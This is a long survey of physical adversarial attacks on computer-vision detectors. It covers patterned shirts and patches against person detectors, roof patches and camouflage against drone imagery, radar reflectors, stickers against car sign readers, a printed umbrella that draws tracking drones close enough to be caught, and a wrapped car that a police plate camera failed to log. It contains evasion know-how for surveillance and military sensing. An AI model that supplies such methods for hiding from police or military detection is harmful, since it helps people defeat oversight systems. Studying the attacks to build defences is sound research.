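To check the method, Yuan and Zhang built models of seven real scenes, each with one object: three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. They then attached printed patterns to the real objects, photographed them from many positions, and rendered the same views in AdvScene, with about 305 images per scene. The target was an image classifier whose inner workings they knew completely, and an attack succeeded if the classifier gave the label they had chosen. For comparison, they also tried the usual shortcut of warping a flat picture of the pattern to fit the new angle and pasting it in.

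The attack succeeded in 45.26% of the real photographs, 45.96% of the AdvScene renders and 51.72% of the warped pictures. Yuan and Zhang define agreement as 100% minus the gap between the real and simulated rates, which gives 99.30% for AdvScene and 93.54% for flat warping. This compares totals, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. It does not mean that 99.30% of the renders gave the same result as the matching photograph. The breakdown by distance and angle is more informative:

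| Distance | Angle | Real photographs | AdvScene | Flat warping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | under 15° | 63% | 59% | 50% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30% | 32% | 58% |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.2% | 0% | 60% |
| 1–3 m | under 15° | 61% | 64% | 44% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49% | 53% | 47% |
| 1–3 m | 45° or more | 67% | 62% | 56% |
| Over 3 m | under 15° | 25% | 42% | 14% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20% | 35% | 8% |

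The biggest difference is in close views from the side, where flat warping predicted 60% success but the real pattern almost never worked. Many published simulations use this kind of warping and may contain the same error. Beyond 3 metres, however, AdvScene overestimated success by about 70%, while flat warping underestimated it by less. Yuan and Zhang therefore base their main conclusions on near and medium distances. The 67% at 1 to 3 metres is also odd, because it is the highest real rate in the table but comes from the steepest angles. With only seven objects, one or two easy ones could have produced it.

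They then used AdvScene on 59 scenes from a public collection of filmed objects and 28 street scenes recorded by Waymo's self-driving cars, with 2,457 rendered views of each scene. Success was highest near the anchor view and often collapsed as the camera turned, moved around the object or backed away. Rolling the camera made little difference, because the pattern keeps its shape and size. Attacks meant to produce one particular wrong label were the most sensitive to changes in view, while those that only had to hide the object from a detector worked over a wider range of views.

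In the street scenes, the range of views in which the pattern worked was asymmetric. A car passes a road sign on one side, so moving the camera one way makes the viewing angle more oblique and moving it the other way does not. The two detectors tested, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, also failed under different conditions, and a pattern that fools two detectors equally well from the anchor view may not do so from other views. Larger patterns worked better, but they still failed at long distances and steep angles.

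These objects were all rigid, and none was a person. The best comparable figures for people come from the 2019 T-shirt. It worked well up to 4 metres away and 20° off centre. Success fell sharply at 30°, where the body hides part of the pattern, and beyond 7 metres the camera could no longer capture the pattern clearly. At 1 to 2 metres, the T-shirt hid a person running on the spot in 63% of frames, but a sitting person in only 32%. In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) wrote that patches on clothes could suffer "catastrophic drops" in success when the viewing angle changed. They made T-shirts, skirts and dresses from cloth covered entirely in a computed texture, so that some of it would face the camera from any side.

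Mounting the camera on a pole narrows the range further. A camera 5 metres above the ground views the chest of a person 5 metres away at a downward angle of about 36°, and the angle drops below 20° only when the person is more than 10 metres away. At that distance, a patch 40 centimetres wide is about 40 pixels wide in the Hikvision picture, and about 9 after the detector shrinks the picture. The angle is therefore too steep for a pattern like the T-shirt's near the pole, and farther away the picture has too little detail unless the camera has a longer lens.

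### How often detectors miss people who wear no pattern

Some people whom a pattern seems to hide would have gone undetected without it. In *A Privacy Enhancing Technique to Evade Detection by Street Video Cameras*, Shams, Nassi and colleagues (2025) filmed a person wearing no pattern and ran five detectors on the video. The detectors' confidence varied with the person's distance and angle, the camera's height and the light. Faster R-CNN's average confidence ranged from 0.55 to 1.0 across positions.

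The study's averages can't be converted into a miss rate, because they include only the boxes that the detector labelled as a person, so a frame in which it found nobody doesn't lower them. But the range is wide enough to affect other results. At the detection threshold of 0.7 set by the T-shirt's designers, somebody in ordinary clothes with an average score of 0.55 would usually count as hidden.

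Covering part of the body also makes people harder to detect, even if the cover is plain. Wu and colleagues pasted grey patches onto people in a large public photo collection. YOLOv2's average precision was 63.6 without a patch, 48.0 with a grey one and 10.7 with a pattern computed against it, so covering alone accounted for about 30% of the drop. When they used the same pattern on a version of Faster R-CNN, the figures were 82.2, 50.0 and 21.5, and covering accounted for more than half. The design still matters, because the YOLOv2 pattern worked poorly when they photographed people holding it upside down.

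Good studies therefore include a control. When Yuan and Zhang test whether a pattern makes an object disappear from the detector's output, they subtract the failures that occur without the pattern and call the remainder the attack gain. Thys, Bagley and the TriPatch team don't make this correction in their digital scores, because they treat whatever the detector found without a patch as the correct answer. Their scores therefore exclude people the detector missed from the start and don't show how many there were.

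### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the distances tested. The TriPatch team measured success at up to 1.5 metres, while Bagley and colleagues started at 2 metres, so both could be right. Distance can't explain the poor results that Biton and colleagues got at half a metre, but they used stock attacks on objects, whereas the TriPatch team designed a new attack for people. Biton and colleagues also reported average confidence, which can fall a long way without hiding anything, or fall only slightly and still push an object below the detection threshold.

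Two teams can get very different results even when they test the same patch with the same measure. Bagley and colleagues and the TriPatch team both tested the patch by Thys and colleagues digitally against YOLOv2, using the same public collection of pedestrian photographs. Both counted the detector's average precision without a patch as 100%. Bagley and colleagues found that the patch reduced it to 25%, and the TriPatch team found that it fell to 6%. Differences in patch size or image resolution may be responsible. The gap is larger than the improvement that either team claims for its own patch over the older one, so ranking patches by scores from different papers is of little use.

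The tests also differ in camera and setting. The T-shirt's designers used a phone, and Bagley and colleagues worked in a laboratory. Huang and colleagues' test, with a Hikvision camera at 5 to 30 metres, is closer to real surveillance, and its results are among the more encouraging for anyone hoping to hide. Their clothing covered far more of the body than a 24-centimetre patch, which probably helps explain why it worked at those distances. But they computed the patterns against detectors they could examine in full.

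Of the advantages researchers have in these tests, knowing which detector to fool is the hardest for a wearer to reproduce. Patterns often have some effect on unfamiliar detectors in digital tests, but much less in physical ones. The YOLOv2 pattern greatly lowered Faster R-CNN's score in digital tests but affected it only slightly when printed as a poster. The same poster did fool FCOS, a detector of a different design that Wu and colleagues had not used to make the pattern, but FCOS resisted the sweatshirts. The weaker results are the better guide for a person who doesn't know which detector a street camera uses.

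## Tests from the air on vehicles

A drone usually films a vehicle from much farther away than a street camera films a person, and the driver can't control the drone's height or direction. For a 2022 RAND report, Zhang and colleagues tested printed patches under these conditions. They drove a Jeep Wrangler around a desert property in California while a professional photographer filmed it with a drone from ground level up to 400 feet (122 metres). They attached some patches to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route.

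The researchers tested three versions of the Faster R-CNN detector, one trained on satellite images, one on photographs taken by aircraft, and one on drone photographs of a Humvee. They computed the patches with full knowledge of these detectors.

### RAND's flight test

The patches worked well when the researchers pasted them into images digitally. A technical paper on the test by Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, gives the average precision of each detector. These are the figures for the larger of two patch sizes:

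| Detector's training images | No patch | Random patch | Computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Aircraft | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Drone, Humvee only | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.02 |

The fall in detection to nearly zero that Zhang and colleagues describe is clear only for the aircraft detector. The satellite detector performed badly even without a patch. The Humvee detector still found the Humvee, with recall (the share of real objects a detector finds) falling only from 0.77 to 0.73. Its precision collapsed because the patch produced many false detections.

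The printed patches, 4 feet (1.2 metres) square, had much less effect. At about 100 feet (30 metres), two of the detectors reported the Jeep as two objects instead of one. Above roughly that height, this effect also disappeared because the camera no longer captured the pattern clearly. Hartnett and colleagues judged the patches more harshly, writing that they could not find a single frame in which the patches worked as intended. The two accounts are compatible, since reporting the Jeep as two objects is an error but does not hide it.

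The team then looked for the cause. Close-up phone photographs of the printed patches still produced many false detections, so printing had not ruined them. Patches pasted digitally into the desert footage also worked, which ruled out the desert setting. Hartnett and colleagues therefore suspected scale. In one digital example, shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its size eliminated its effect.

The printed patches were much further from their intended scale than that. The researchers had computed the satellite patch for images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, so the patch, 160 pixels wide, represented a square 48 metres wide. They printed it about 40 times smaller. They also used expectation over transformation, the usual method for making a pattern work at different sizes and angles, on only one patch. They optimised that patch for a range of sizes, but it did no better.

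The 100-foot limit therefore applies only to these patches and this camera. With a typical small-drone lens, which covers 84 degrees, a picture 1,920 pixels wide would show the printed patch about 43 pixels across at 100 feet and 11 at 400 feet, though the designs were 160 or 320 pixels wide.

### Pattern size, viewing angle and video

Zhang and colleagues argue that real surveillance would be harder to fool than their drone. They estimate that fooling an aircraft that flies at 25,000 feet and watches from up to 250 kilometres away would take a patch at least as large as a football field. If a 4-foot patch stops working at 100 feet, a patch would have to be about 1,000 feet wide to fool the same camera at 25,000 feet.

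A surveillance aircraft would carry a much longer lens, but this would magnify both the vehicle and the patch, so their relative size matters more than the distance. The aircraft photographs used to train one of the RAND detectors show 15 centimetres of ground per pixel. At that scale, a car 4.5 metres long spans 30 pixels and a patch 1.2 metres wide spans 8. If a detector can recognise a car 30 pixels long, the patch designer has only 8 by 8 pixels with which to prevent it.

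The viewing angle reduces this further. A camera 250 kilometres away at 25,000 feet views the ground at an angle of less than 2 degrees, so a flat patch on a roof appears at about 3% of its true length or less. In RAND's own test, with a drone 400 feet up and 1,300 feet away, the patch would still appear at only about 30%. The driver could also put patterns on the sides, but would need one for every direction from which an aircraft might look.

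Zhang and colleagues estimated one correct identification every 3.3 seconds, assuming a patch far better than the ones they tested. At 30 frames a second, a patch that works in 99% of frames fails in 30 × 0.01 = 0.3 frames a second on average, or once every 1 ÷ 0.3 = 3.3 seconds. They considered this often enough for a clever program to track a car, which would cover about 46 metres between identifications at 50 kilometres an hour.

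Like the repeated-frames formula, the estimate assumes independent errors. It also assumes that the software can join isolated detections. A tracker that requires detections in about six consecutive frames would almost never start a track from isolated ones.

### Patches that worked from 40 and 60 metres

An earlier test at the University of Adelaide went much better for the attackers. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, printed patches for three cars and filmed them from a tenth-floor balcony, 40 metres above a side street, and from a drone 60 metres above a car park. They placed either a sheet measuring 1.19 by 0.84 metres on the roof or three strips on the ground around the car, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide. They had full knowledge of the target detector, YOLOv3, which was released in 2018.

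Woo and Lee, at Incheon National University in South Korea, revisited this experiment in 2026 with new digital tests. They used the same detector design and added a third placement, with strips on only two sides of the car. The printed results in their paper come from the original field test, not a second one. The table's caption credits Du and colleagues, and the scores and frame totals match the 2021 paper.

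In Woo and Lee's digital tests, the three strips around the car reduced the detector's objectness scores by 86%, compared with 73% for the roof patch and 67% for strips on two sides. They conclude that the three strips were the most effective digitally. However, the roof patch lowered average precision slightly more, from 56 to 6.0, compared with 7.5 for the three strips and 10.9 for the two strips.

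Once printed, the roof patch clearly worked better. The table shows the share of its original objectness score that each car kept in the 2021 field test:

| Place and camera height | Placement | Car | Score remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street, 40 m | Roof | Grey | 25–34% |
| Street, 40 m | Roof | White | 20–29% |
| Street, 40 m | Around the car | Grey | 43% |
| Street, 40 m | Around the car | White | 75% |
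| Car park, 60 m | Roof | Blue | 21% |
| Car park, 60 m | Roof | Grey | 51% |
| Car park, 60 m | Roof | White | 75% |

Woo and Lee suggest that the roof patch held up better because it moves with the car. The effect of strips on the ground depends on their exact position relative to the car, which a small placement error or a change of viewpoint can alter.

A typical car scored about 0.9 without a patch, and the detector's threshold was 0.5, so a patch usually had to reduce the score to less than about 55% of its original value to hide the car. By that measure, the roof patches probably hid the cars on the street in many frames but often failed to hide the white car in the car park.

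Part of the drop may also come from covering the roof. Du and colleagues did not film a printed random pattern for comparison, but in their digital tests a random patch on the roof lowered scores by 29% in the street and 51% in the car park. In the car park, the printed patches lowered the grey car's score by 49% and the white car's by 25%, no more than the random patch did digitally. The street results are better evidence that the design mattered.

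The test produced 7,351 frames, but they showed only three cars in two places. The designers also computed each patch from hundreds of photographs of the same street or car park, taken from the same height, an advantage few drivers would have.

The Adelaide roof patch was smaller than RAND's patches and worked at up to twice the height at which they lost their effect, so patch size can't fully explain why RAND's failed. Du and colleagues matched the patch's size in the training images to its real size, varied its angle and brightness, and designed it to lower the car's score. RAND's patches mostly lacked this preparation and were designed to cause errors of any kind.

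The two tests suggest that a printed patch can weaken an old detector from 40 to 60 metres away if the designer knows the detector and can photograph the place from the camera's position beforehand. A patch computed from general aerial images may fail completely, even when the designer knows the detector. The tests provide little evidence about cameras several kilometres away, though the patch would cover fewer pixels at that range unless the lens made up for the distance.

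### Recent tests with decals and whole-car patterns

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured the effect of height more systematically, in a simulated city. They placed a decal 2 metres wide on a box truck and two pickups and tested it mainly against segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image instead of drawing boxes. Against one model that they knew completely, the success rate with the camera almost directly overhead was:

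| Camera height | Attack success |
|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 69% |
| 30–40 m | 18% |
| 40–50 m | 7% |
| 50–63 m | 4% |

Across all heights, success also fell as the camera moved away from straight overhead, from 29% within 10 degrees to zero beyond 60 degrees.

The decal had little effect on detectors. Shrestha and colleagues compared it with a decal of the same size that they had not optimised against any model. Against four detectors, including one they had full knowledge of, the optimised decals never outperformed the comparison decal by more than 2.6 percentage points.

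Their results also help explain why the Adelaide patches worked. When they computed a separate printable decal for each of 24 images, every decal succeeded. A single decal that had to work on every vehicle and at every height succeeded in 42% of the same images. Knowing where the camera will be therefore helps a designer greatly, but the driver of a vehicle hiding from a drone seldom knows this.

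Shrestha and colleagues then printed the decal for two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances scaled to match flight at 21 to 49 metres. The decal failed in all 21 trials. With so few trials, the true success rate could still be as high as 13%. The decal had succeeded 5% of the time against the same detector in simulation, and at that rate 21 straight failures would happen about a third of the time. The researchers stress that they did not test a full-size vehicle outdoors.

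Patterns that cover the whole car are visible from any side. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) compared several such patterns in simulation. The table gives YOLOv3's average precision for the car with ordinary paint and with two earlier designs, FCA and ACTIVE.

| Camera angle above horizontal | Ordinary paint | FCA | ACTIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
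| 0° | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| 30° | 96% | 40% | 19% |
| 45° | 85% | 11% | 0% |
| 60° | 45% | 3% | 0% |

The patterns appear to work best from above, which would help a driver hide from drones. However, YOLOv3 also detected the ordinary car less reliably from above, so the results at 60 degrees partly reflect the detector's weakness at that angle. The results at 30 and 45 degrees are more convincing because YOLOv3 still detected the ordinary car well at those angles.

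Other recent physical tests lacked either a full-size vehicle or an aircraft, so they don't show how a camouflaged vehicle would look from a drone a hundred metres up. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) projected camouflage onto printed model cars 18 centimetres long. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) put printed camouflage on a full-size Audi, but tested it against the models that self-driving cars use to detect other traffic.

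### Reflectors against radar

Printed colours don't affect radar, so Zhang and colleagues examined the use of corner reflectors against synthetic aperture radar. This radar combines many echoes received by a moving aircraft into a detailed image, and it works at night and through vegetation. A corner reflector is a cheap metal object with three faces at right angles that sends a strong echo back towards the radar. A reflector one foot wide can produce an echo bright enough to obscure nearby objects.

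This test took place entirely on a computer. The researchers trained a detector to find and identify ten types of military vehicle in radar images, then added simulated reflections:

- Without reflectors, the detector's average precision was 57%.
- With a reflector at the centre of each vehicle, it fell to 32%.
- With reflectors placed at random in the scene, it stayed at 57%.
- After retraining on vehicles with reflectors, it returned to 56%.

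The researchers tested the retrained detector on the same kind of reflector, in the same position, as it had seen in retraining. The result shows how quickly a known trick can become less effective, but not whether the detector could handle new arrangements. The researchers did not test larger reflectors, though they expected that a large enough one could hide a whole scene. They considered reflectors a poor choice anyway, because bright spots attract attention and might lead the other side to check with an ordinary camera.

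### Whether plain concealment works better

The flight test doesn't establish RAND's finding that simpler ways of hiding are often cheaper and more effective, because Hartnett and colleagues never flew the drone over a Jeep under a camouflage net. They acknowledge that they did not make this comparison.

Zhang and colleagues compared computed and simple methods directly on sound recordings. A program that identified speakers was right 82% of the time on untouched recordings and 70% after a computed attack. Adding static instead lowered its accuracy to 56%, and reducing the sampling rate lowered it to 32%. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the computed attack, because its inventors had designed it to fool transcription software, not speaker identification. It is also weak evidence about nets and paint.

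The best evidence that patterns made without knowledge of the detector can make vehicles harder to detect comes from the control patterns in tests of computed patches. In Woo and Lee's digital street images, a patch of random noise on the roof lowered the detector's average precision from 56% to 20%, about 70% of the reduction that the computed patch achieved. But the patch was pasted over cars in digital images, so the result may not apply to real camouflage nets. In Shrestha and colleagues' tests, ordinary decals made detectors lose only 1% to 5% of the vehicles they had found without them.

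Evidence about real nets and foliage is less direct. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) collected web photographs of seven types of military vehicle under foliage, netting and multispectral camouflage, which is meant to work against several kinds of sensor. The pictures were taken close up and from the ground, and the vehicles generally remained visible. The main difficulty was telling one type from another, which could still help an army conceal which weapons it has. The collection probably understates how well camouflage hides vehicles, because people seldom publish photographs in which the vehicle can't be seen.

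In Saab's *Why camouflage designers can't ignore AI*, Alexander Schwegmann of Germany's Fraunhofer Institute warns that AI learns recurring features, so overly uniform camouflage tends to be easier to classify. Saab sells camouflage and has a commercial interest in the warning, but the reasoning matches RAND's result with reflectors.

Armies test conventional camouflage outdoors. SPARTANAT's *Testing of new camouflage systems* (2026) reports that in summer 2025 the Swiss procurement agency armasuisse tested multispectral nets, camouflaged vehicles and inflatable decoys against drones, radar and thermal sensors. The most direct test of RAND's conclusion would compare such a net with a computed pattern on the same vehicle, observed by the same drone.

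The Adelaide roof patch was a sheet of coated paper, but its designers needed the detector and hundreds of photographs of the scene. Crews can use a net without either, and it can also hide a vehicle from people. Commercial products designed to counter AI may cost much more than a sheet of paper. NextGenDefense reports that a vehicle cover from the company Kallisto AI costs 0.1% to 10% of the vehicle's value, or $1,000 to $100,000 for a $1 million vehicle. The company tested a digital version in 2025 and planned trials of two prototypes in Ukraine.

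RAND's conclusion is therefore plausible on cost and practicality, but its claim about effectiveness is unproven. It also covers only hiding, because Zhang and colleagues left decoys for future work. They did so because of limited time and resources and their sponsor's preference, even though their patches produced false detections more readily than they hid anything. They noted that a flood of false alarms might force the other side to ignore its software, but would also give it examples for retraining.

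## Tests on commercial products: road-sign readers and tracking drones

In most of the tests described so far, the researchers chose the detector and could examine it. Car and drone makers usually keep their software secret, so an attacker has to develop the attack on a substitute model and rely on it also working on the real product.

Many products also store their detections, so a sign that the camera picked up once may still count after it has gone out of view. Some use the detections to steer, which changes what the camera films next. A pattern can therefore fool the detector without changing what the product does. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks caused more than 70% misdetection but failed against a full driving system with tracking, planning and control.

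Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) ran an early test on a commercial product in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*. They tried to make a car's sign reader misread speed limits, and could see only its final output. They generated about 1,500 altered signs with one model, showed them on a television to a second model, and printed a small selection of the best. On a test track in Israel, about 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and did so on almost every lap. The researchers had expected less than 5%. But the 40% applies only to these selected signs and to one car, and it includes signs that made the reader freeze for about a minute.

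### Four cars and thirty combinations

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports a broader test on four car models from 2023 and 2024. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, the researchers don't reveal which result belongs to which model. One car recognised stop signs, two recognised speed limits and one recognised both, so there were five functions to attack.

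The researchers tested three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign: RP2 (2018), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). They computed each attack on two substitute models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave 30 combinations across five functions. For each combination they drove past the altered sign three times, making 90 passes in all. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

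In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack had no effect. In the other two, it worked on all three passes, so the overall success rate was 6 out of 90 passes, or 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against unfamiliar models. Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the same car, which still recognised the altered speed-limit signs.

The originally reported transfer rates also poorly predicted which attacks would work. FTE had the highest rate, 89.8%, and its designers had fooled a commercial car with it, but it failed on all four cars tested here. RP2 had the lowest rate, 18.9%, but was one of the two attacks that succeeded.

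Wang and colleagues had to rebuild all three attacks because nobody had published the code. On the models used in the original papers, their versions of RP2 and FTE performed about as well as the originals and their version of SIB performed better, so bad copies probably don't explain the failures.

With only three passes per combination, three successes are consistent with a true success rate as low as 37%, and three failures with one as high as 63%. The pattern across all 90 passes is more reliable. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign readers sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate counts every car sold by five brands, but they tested only one model each from four of those brands.

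### Why hiding a sign is harder than creating one

To find out why the attacks failed so often, the researchers tested how long each car stored a sign:

1. They parked the car and showed it an ordinary sign for one to three seconds.
2. They removed the sign and waited 20 to 60 seconds.
3. They drove past the place where the sign had been and watched the display.

Every time, three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorization. After one detection, the car stores the sign's type and location and keeps them until it has passed that location, however long that takes. Ordinary trackers typically drop an object after three seconds or less without a detection.

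A hiding attack against such a car has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. An appearing attack has to work only once. Wang and colleagues put this into a formula. They divide the approach into m periods, each just long enough for the car to store a sign:

m = d ÷ (v × t)

where d is the distance over which the car can normally detect the sign, v is the car's speed and t is the time it needs to store a sign. If h₁ to hₘ are the chances that a pattern hides the sign in each period, and a₁ to aₘ the chances that a pattern creates a false one, then the chances of success for the whole approach are:

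- Hiding: h₁ × h₂ × … × hₘ
- Appearing: 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aₘ)

With five periods and a 50% chance of success in each, a hiding attack, which must work in every period, succeeds 3.1% of the time, while an appearing attack, which must work in at least one, succeeds 96.9% of the time. A score averaged over frames would be 50% for both. If the success rates per period are equal, hiding can never be easier than appearing, because an attack that works in every period also works in at least one.

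The formula treats the periods as independent, which exaggerates the gap. If a pattern either worked throughout an approach or failed throughout it, both kinds of attack would succeed 50% of the time. The two successful attacks on real cars may have been closer to this case, because they kept the sign hidden for the whole approach on all three passes.

The researchers then printed the three hiding attacks, tested them outdoors against research models at up to 30 metres, and calculated how well they would work against a car with this kind of memory. The "known model" is the one they used to compute the attack, and the "other models" are six they hadn't used.

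| Attack | Known model, average by frame | Known model, with memory | Other models, average by frame | Other models, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

An average across frames can mislead. RP2, for example, hid the sign in every frame at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres, when a driver has almost reached the sign. With memory, RP2 and FTE score higher on the other models than on the known one, probably because they hid the sign from one or two of the six models at nearly all distances, which raises the average.

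SIB also has a version that makes a false stop sign appear. Counted by frame against a known model, the hiding version succeeded about three times as often as the appearing version. With memory included, hiding succeeded 45.1% of the time and appearing 87.6%. Against the other models, the figures were 12.4% and 64.2%. These figures are calculated, and Wang and colleagues tried only hiding attacks on the four cars, so they did not confirm on a product that creating a false sign is easier than hiding a real one.

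Memory also can't explain all the failed attacks. The one car without memory resisted every attack, and the only car that any attack fooled had memory. Some sign readers may be harder to fool with patterns computed on public models.

The low test speed also made the attacks harder. Wang and colleagues drove in a rooftop car park with a limit of 5 miles an hour. At that speed, the last 30 metres take about 13 seconds, compared with about two seconds at 30 miles an hour. If a car needs one second to store a sign and a pattern hides the sign in 80% of those seconds, the researchers' formula gives the pattern a success rate of roughly 5% at the slower speed and 60% at the faster one. The 6.67% figure may therefore understate how often these attacks would work on a road. The weather probably helped the attacks, if anything, since all the tests took place on sunny afternoons in steady light.

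### What road signs can show about surveillance

Road signs are only a proxy for the people and vehicles that surveillance systems look for. A sign is flat and rigid, has a standard design and faces the traffic, so a pattern on it avoids the folding and turning that spoil a pattern printed on a shirt. The car's camera also gets a better picture as it approaches the sign, while a person may cross a street camera's view without coming any closer. Police can search stored surveillance footage days later, but nobody reviews a car's video after it misses a sign.

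The test is still useful because it measures how well patterns transfer to products that their designer couldn't examine, and anyone trying to fool a street camera faces the same problem. Surveillance systems also keep records, so a driver whose car is logged at one junction can't undo that by hiding from the next camera. If a pattern hid a car from each camera 90% of the time, and the cameras' errors were independent, the car would get past ten cameras unseen only about 35% of the time. Creating a false record takes only one success, although a person may check the record afterwards. Decoys in war are appearing attacks and also need only one success.

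### An umbrella that draws a drone closer

Many consumer drones can follow a person automatically. The user draws a box around the person on a screen, and a tracker then keeps the box on them. The drone does not directly measure its distance from the person, so it moves to keep the box at its original size. If the box shrinks, the drone flies forward.

In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) used a printed umbrella to draw a tracking drone closer to the person it was following. When the person opens the umbrella towards the camera, the tracker locks onto a small part of the pattern instead of the whole person. The tracker's box shrinks, so the drone approaches to restore the box to its original size. If the box shrinks to half its width, the drone has to halve its distance.

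In this attack, the tracker still reports the right person in roughly the right place and gets only the size wrong, unlike in hiding and appearing attacks. Xie and colleagues chose this error because if a drone merely loses its target, its operator can soon select the person again, whereas a drone that comes close enough can be caught with a net gun or knocked down.

Most printed patterns become less effective with distance, but here the control loop helps the attacker because each error brings the camera closer and gives it a sharper view of the pattern. Some of the umbrellas use this effect to shrink the box further as the drone approaches.

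#### Tests with full knowledge of the tracker

Xie and colleagues built their own drone and ran four public tracking models on it. For safety, an experimenter in this test carried the drone towards the umbrella by hand instead of flying it. The experimenter started from seven distances between 6 and 12 metres, and each time stopped when the box had returned to its original size. The team then checked whether the drone had come within 9 metres, the range of a net gun; within 6 metres, where another known attack on drone cameras works; or within half a metre, where someone could hit it.

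All six umbrellas brought the drone within 9 metres in every trial, but some trials started closer than that. Two umbrellas, both of the kind designed to keep shrinking the box, brought it within half a metre every time, and the other four never did.

Each 100% result comes from only seven trials, in the same place and with the same person as in the videos used to compute the patterns. The drone was also carried by hand, so wind didn't affect its path and it couldn't overshoot or brake for an obstacle. The test shows that the tracker's error persists as the camera gets closer, but not how a flying drone would respond to that error.

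The patterns transferred poorly between trackers. Xie and colleagues measured this digitally, with a score that would be 50% if the box always shrank to exactly half. The umbrellas designed to keep shrinking the box averaged 53.6% against the tracker they were made for and 4.0% against the others. The simpler umbrellas fell from 33.9% to 13.1%. The best single pattern, a simpler one that happened to look like a standing person, averaged 18.2% on trackers it wasn't designed for.

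#### Flights with three consumer drones

The researchers then flew three commercial drones whose software they couldn't examine, ten times each. Only the umbrella with the human-like shape worked on them. The table gives the share of flights in which each drone came within the stated distance.

| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
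| DJI Neo | about 2 m | started closer | started closer | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | started closer | started closer | 80% |

These results are better than the transfer scores suggest, and they come from drones in free flight. But six successes in ten flights are compatible with a true success rate from about 26% to 88%. The two drones that crashed had only two metres to cover. They are also very light, and Xie and colleagues suspect that they lack tracker checks that the Mini 4 Pro has. According to DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, the HoverAir X1 has no obstacle sensors, so it could not check its camera data against another sensor.

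As a control, Xie and colleagues opened a plain black umbrella in ten further tests. None of the drones reacted, so covering the person wasn't enough. Another printed umbrella with similar brightness also failed, which suggests the design mattered.

It is less clear that the design had to be computed. In the digital tests, a photograph of the tracked person scored 46.3% against one tracker, while the simpler pattern that was computed for that tracker and later worked on the products scored 42.0%. The photograph did much worse with a different person or place. Xie and colleagues report no flights with a photograph, so the drones may have reacted to anything that looked like a small person.

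The user also has to notice the drone and aim the umbrella at it. In simulation, aiming errors of up to about 10 degrees made little difference, but the effect dropped sharply at 30 degrees. Bystanders might not find the umbrella odd, since only ten of 200 people surveyed picked the FlyTrap umbrella as the most suspicious of nine. A police officer watching a suspect through the drone's camera would presumably be more suspicious.

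### Police and military drones

The consumer drones in these tests follow people from at most about 20 metres. Police drones can work from much farther away. Popular Science's *A new drone might help cops stop high-speed car chases* reports that Skydio's X10, which also has infrared sensors, can read a number plate from 800 feet (244 metres). Xie and colleagues found that some umbrellas still shrank the box at 30 or 40 metres in phone video, but they didn't test longer distances.

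Distance alone wouldn't protect the drone, because a telephoto lens could restore the pattern's detail at 244 metres. But the person would have to know the drone was there and where to aim the umbrella. The umbrella would also have to shrink the tracker's box to less than 4% of its original width to bring the drone within the 9-metre range of a net gun. Halving the distance would leave the drone 122 metres away, with a better view of the person than before.

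Police drones often also have an operator. Skydio describes officers using the telephoto camera to watch and follow people from a safe distance. An operator who saw the drone descend towards an umbrella could take over the controls, and one already steering would not be relying on the tracker. The military version, the X10D, has a thermal camera and can fly autonomously in the dark, according to a Skydio data sheet. The printed pattern would do little against the thermal camera, although an umbrella might block some body heat.

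Drawing an attack drone closer does not protect its target, because the drone is already flying in to hit it. A pattern might shift the point of impact, but only from the person to an umbrella in the person's hand.

Consumer drones do share a general tracking method with police and military drones. Any drone that judges distance only by the size of the box around its target could make the same error, whatever its range. Xie went further in *UC Irvine Researchers Expose Critical Security Vulnerability in Autonomous Drones* (Bell, 2026), saying that the use of autonomous drones in law enforcement should be reconsidered. The tests justify checking police drones for this weakness, but they don't show that those drones have it.

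Nobody appears to have published such a check on a police, border or military drone. In February 2026, DroneXL predicted that researchers would demonstrate a similar attack on one within six months, but by early December no demonstration seemed to be public.

### A wrapped car and a police camera

The only public test on a product that police use involved a roadside camera. In 2026 the security researcher Bill Swearingen covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a computed pattern and drove it past a working camera made by Flock, a US company that supplies number-plate readers to police. The camera recorded the car on video, but its detection software logged nothing, according to the security company Bitdefender, citing an interview with TechCrunch. Swearingen said the wheels had been a challenge.

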